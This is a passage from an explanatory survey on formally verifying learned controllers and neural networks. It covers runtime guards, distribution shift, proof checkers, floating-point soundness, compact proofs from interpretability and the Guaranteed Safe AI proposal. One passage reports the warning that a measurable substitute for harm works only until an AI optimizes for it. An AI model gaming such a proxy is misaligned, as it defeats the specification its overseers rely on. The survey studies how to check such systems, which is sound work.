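Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard to TaxiNet, based on patterns of neuron activity that had accompanied large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images. TaxiNet chose the correct position band for 66% of accepted images, compared with 62% of all images, and the correct heading band for 76%, compared with 70%. The improvement was modest for the error that mattered most. When the aircraft was far to the left, TaxiNet still placed it in the center in 32% of accepted images, compared with 38% of all such images.

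When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model treats rejections as independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179^10, or about 1 in 30 million. But if fog causes the rejections, the guard will probably reject all ten images, and the system will abort far more often than the model predicts. The system also needs a safe way to abort, such as stopping where no other aircraft will hit it.

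Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that can flag when an activation leaves the permitted region, but not when the detector has missed a bend.

### When the controller changes the distribution

A new controller may visit different states from those in the calibration runs, which can invalidate a statistical guarantee. If it visits some states up to 20 times as often as the old one did, a 1% failure rate could rise to 20%, even if the errors in each state stay the same. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) limits the effect of such shifts separately in each region of the state space. But this requires knowing how much the distribution has changed, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, including images.

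The controller may also change how others behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that calibration itself can cause this. An engineer measures prediction errors under an ordinary controller and uses them to set a safety margin. The margin makes the car more cautious, and other drivers react to that, so the margin no longer fits their behavior.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They wanted a calibrated radius around the pedestrian's predicted path to contain the pedestrian in 90% of runs. When they calibrated the radius only once, the share fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each new plan also left it near zero at first, because each radius was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous plan.

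Their solution adds a margin for the change of plan:

new radius ≥ calibrated radius + β · (largest change in any action)

Here β is the most the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. The new plan depends on the new radius, so the method has to solve for both. Suppose changing the radius by 1 m changes the plan enough to move the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m. If the current radius is 2 m and the calibrated one is 0.6 m, the next radius is 1.07 m. The method approaches the smaller radius over several rounds. In the simulation, the share stayed at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78.

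The guarantee requires a valid β and a starting radius known to be safe. An engineer can estimate β from data, but a pedestrian who reacts more strongly than anyone in the data could invalidate the estimate. The correction is not always necessary. In a second simulation, with six small drones, even the methods without the correction avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to keep their distance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to controllers that react to the system's state as it moves.

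Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording their calibration runs with the same controller that they verify. If an engineer retrains that controller to fix a failure the verifier found, she has to record new runs and calibrate again.

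## Checking the checker, and what must still be trusted

Every guarantee described so far depends on software that may have bugs. Engineers can reduce this risk by having a large, untrusted program search for a proof and a small, trusted one check it. The search may need clever shortcuts and weeks of computing, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows a fixed rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People then need to understand the checker, but not the proof or the system that found it.

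The training loop in *Neural Abstractions* uses a solver to check the network, so a badly trained network cannot cause a false guarantee. Users still have to trust the solver, which is a complicated program.

### Proofs about neural networks

Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, checks whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. If it finds such an input, anyone can confirm this by running the network on it. If it reports that there is none, the claim may cover infinitely many inputs, so users need some other reason to believe it.

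Marabou can therefore produce a proof. It considers two cases for a ReLU neuron, on and off, then splits each case again for another neuron, and continues until every case leads to a contradiction. Each case comes with a list of linear inequalities, and Marabou supplies multipliers that turn the list into an impossible statement. For example, no numbers satisfy all three of these inequalities:

*x* + *y* ≤ 1, −*x* ≤ −0.6, −*y* ≤ −0.6

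Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such a list has no solution. The checker confirms that no case is missing and does the additions.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker that does these additions in exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect the result. A machine-checked proof shows that the checker's core uses the Farkas lemma correctly. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which presents an earlier version, reports that the exact arithmetic adds little overhead.

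Producing the proofs takes more computation. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, the proof takes up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts. Elboher and colleagues want to reduce the computation and memory needed by shrinking the network first. Their method combines a Marabou proof about the small network with a proof that the small network over-approximates the original.

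A tool called CORA shrinks the network by deleting neurons with similar output ranges and adding an interval to make up for them. In one example, three neurons have outputs in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and the next neuron multiplies them by 1, 1 and −5. CORA replaces all three with an unknown number between −0.55 and −0.45, so the small network's possible outputs include every output of the original. A program checks this step, without relying on CORA's reasons for merging those neurons, by recomputing the intervals layer by layer and confirming that the remaining weights are unchanged.

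If the small network has a forbidden output that the original lacks, CORA makes the abstraction more precise and the verifier runs again. The method produces proofs only after the verifier finds the small network safe. Elboher and colleagues expect the method to make proofs much shorter, but had not yet implemented it, so they report no proof sizes, checking times or memory use. The savings will depend on how far a network can shrink before the intervals become too wide to prove anything.

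The checker in this design receives the exact weights of both networks, but nobody can give it an equally complete description of a robot on a real floor.

### Rounding and deployment

Even a flawless checker proves a statement about a mathematical model of the network, which differs slightly from the network that runs on a chip. Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but deployed networks usually run in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. As a result, the order of operations can change the answer. In the common double-precision format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of neural network verifiers.

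Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem. A verifier may correctly bound the output of the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network adds numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and can vary from run to run. They built networks whose behavior changed with the precision or order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding error in advance, as a possible solution.

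Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes exactly and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness. It certifies that changing an image by up to ε will not change the network's classification. To do so, it checks that the chosen class's score exceeds every other score by more than *L*ε, where *L* bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change. Since *L* is usually an overestimate, the extra margin might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

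For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter, and a search at the standard values found none. Murray then altered the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier to magnify its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates for its test images became false. The certifier could not detect the change because it analyzes the network as if it were computed without rounding, and that version behaved almost as before.

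Murray solves this by requiring a larger lead, equal to *L*ε plus a bound on the rounding error at every image within ε. The new check rejected every certificate the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. It certified almost as many correctly classified images as the old check, except on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the certifications lost on CIFAR-10.

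Murray developed the proofs with help from AI tools, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Rocq checks that each step follows, but not whether the theorem expresses what its author meant, so Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. The certifier is a separate Python program with no such proof, so a coding error in it could still produce a false certificate.

### Proofs built from explanations

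An explanation of how a network works might reduce the number of cases a verifier needs to check. But such explanations can be wrong, as research on sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction shows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use an explanation without assuming it is correct.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92% of them. By examining the weights, the researchers found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copy the numbers they attend to.

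A *compact proof* turns such an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy, using less computation than testing every input. It consists of a program that calculates the minimum from the network's weights and a proof that, for any network, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Researchers use the explanation only to choose which simplifications the program makes. The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed minimum but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

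Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. One uses a mathematical property of attention to avoid testing inputs with four different numbers. It tests sequences containing only the input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. If the network is right on all of these sequences, it is right on the input. Shorter proofs also group numbers far below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

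| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but the last two rows show that better understanding of the network can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The third strategy uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly depend on one of the numbers. It handles the average of those parts separately and assumes the worst only about the small variation around that average. Other short strategies guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

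Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier builds an idealized network that follows a given explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealized network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 6, the verifier counts the input as an error.

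With Wu and colleagues' own explanation, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as testing every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of these worked differently from the explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave a vacuous bound for every network. That explanation may still be right, since Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a proof. However, they found that the intervention tests used to support it gave similar results on a network it could not describe.

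Both studies prove accuracy on tasks where someone can write down the right answer to every input. A compact proof that a language model never deceives would first need a formal definition of deception.

### Error that nobody can explain

Larger networks create another difficulty because an explanation leaves out many small effects, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. If ten effects can each shift a score by up to 1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10. If the shifts were independent and random, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total would typically be around 3.

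Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in their one-layer networks. The product of four matrices determines how much attention each number receives, and a very simple matrix approximates that product well. But when they simplified the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became vacuous. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

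*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes up another obstacle, which is that people had to write each compact proof strategy by hand. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε in one layer, it is off by at most

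*K*ε + (new error)

in the next, where *K* is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If *K* is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. The researchers penalized these interactions while training a crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without it. The researchers' bounds are informative for individual layers of a certain type, but still vacuous for the whole model.

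In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using *renormalization*, a method from physics, to determine which details a proof can safely ignore. Renormalization repeatedly averages out the finest details of a physical system and adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Some quantities matter less with each step, so physicists can drop them. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find similar levels of detail in neural networks and to prove limits on how much the discarded details can affect the rest.

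So far this is only a research agenda. The researchers do not claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory, and they have not yet determined what should count as fine or coarse detail in a network. They also acknowledge that the method may provide only diagnostics, not guarantees. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover cases where a tiny detail has a large effect, such as a rare phrase that triggers a security flaw.

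### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design for proving AI systems safe in the outside world. It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

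"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each component. World models run from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world and so doesn't need a model. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4. Most of the world models in robot safety filters would be at level 1.

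The proposal allows for an inexact world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to over-approximate the world where feasible. A model of human behavior, for example, could allow a set of possible actions instead of predicting one. The proof can also account for the remaining uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.0001, this is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which again raises the question of how well the model matches the world.

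Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second reply is weaker, because an AI needs to predict only what its own plan will do, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that people cannot audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

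The specification raises similar problems. An engineer can define a collision between two cars, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work well until an AI optimizes for it. They suggest specifying the behavior of a whole system where possible. For a self-driving car, this could mean defining a safe distance from pedestrians without defining what counts as correctly recognizing one.

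In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this design only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, names the talk as one of the two most substantive critiques. The disagreement is partly about whether writing a formal model helps people notice bad assumptions. The braking robot's engineer would have had to state a maximum stopping distance in such a model, but she could still have forgotten that floors can be wet.

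Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program based on similar ideas, called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI to build a general-purpose workflow for producing systems with safety guarantees, but has since canceled that part of the program. The explanation given in a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025) was that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds that international agreement on using such a workflow as a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modeling and verification, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications.

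AI may greatly reduce the human work needed for proofs about software. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could do much of this specialized work, and Murray has already used AI tools to develop proofs about rounding.

Software is a favorable case because the program's text describes the system almost completely. Even so, each theorem covers only what its statement includes. For example, a theorem that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover larger inputs or show that the program computes the right answers. If proofs took less effort, engineers could verify more such statements, but people would still have to decide which statements matter and whether the surrounding world behaves as assumed.

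### Where the checking can stop

A verifier can end the regress by relying on a trusted checker, on fresh data from deployment or on a second learned model. For the braking robot, a checker can establish that braking at 3 m is safe if no floor requires more than 3 m. Once people have read the checker's code, they can rely on any proof it accepts, even one written by an AI they do not trust. But they still have to trust the hardware that runs the checker, and no proof can show that the building has no oily floor.

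Fresh data can test that assumption directly, at least for the floors the robot meets, but the amount needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a safety intervention. If failures occur independently, those miles support the conclusion that the car fails less than once per million miles with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would require three million such miles. They also note that the result could become outdated if other drivers change their behavior around such cars. If a single failure would be catastrophic, waiting for deployment data to reveal it is unacceptable.

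A second learned model takes less computation to run and can monitor the system continuously, but its own error rate needs checking. If two detectors each miss 1 hazard in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if both were trained on recordings of dry floors, they may miss the same hazards, in which case the second adds nothing. The ensemble in the slippery-car experiment failed this way. A second model that takes only the first model's latents as input also cannot detect a hazard if the encoder has discarded the information about it.

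A learned model is safer proposing ideas that something else tests. The engineer could ask one to list unusual floors, measure the robot's stopping distance on each, and have a checker prove that the braking rule works for the longest distance plus a margin. A bad suggestion would waste an afternoon of testing. But if neither the model nor the engineer thought of oil, the proof would still pass even though nobody had measured the stopping distance on an oily floor.
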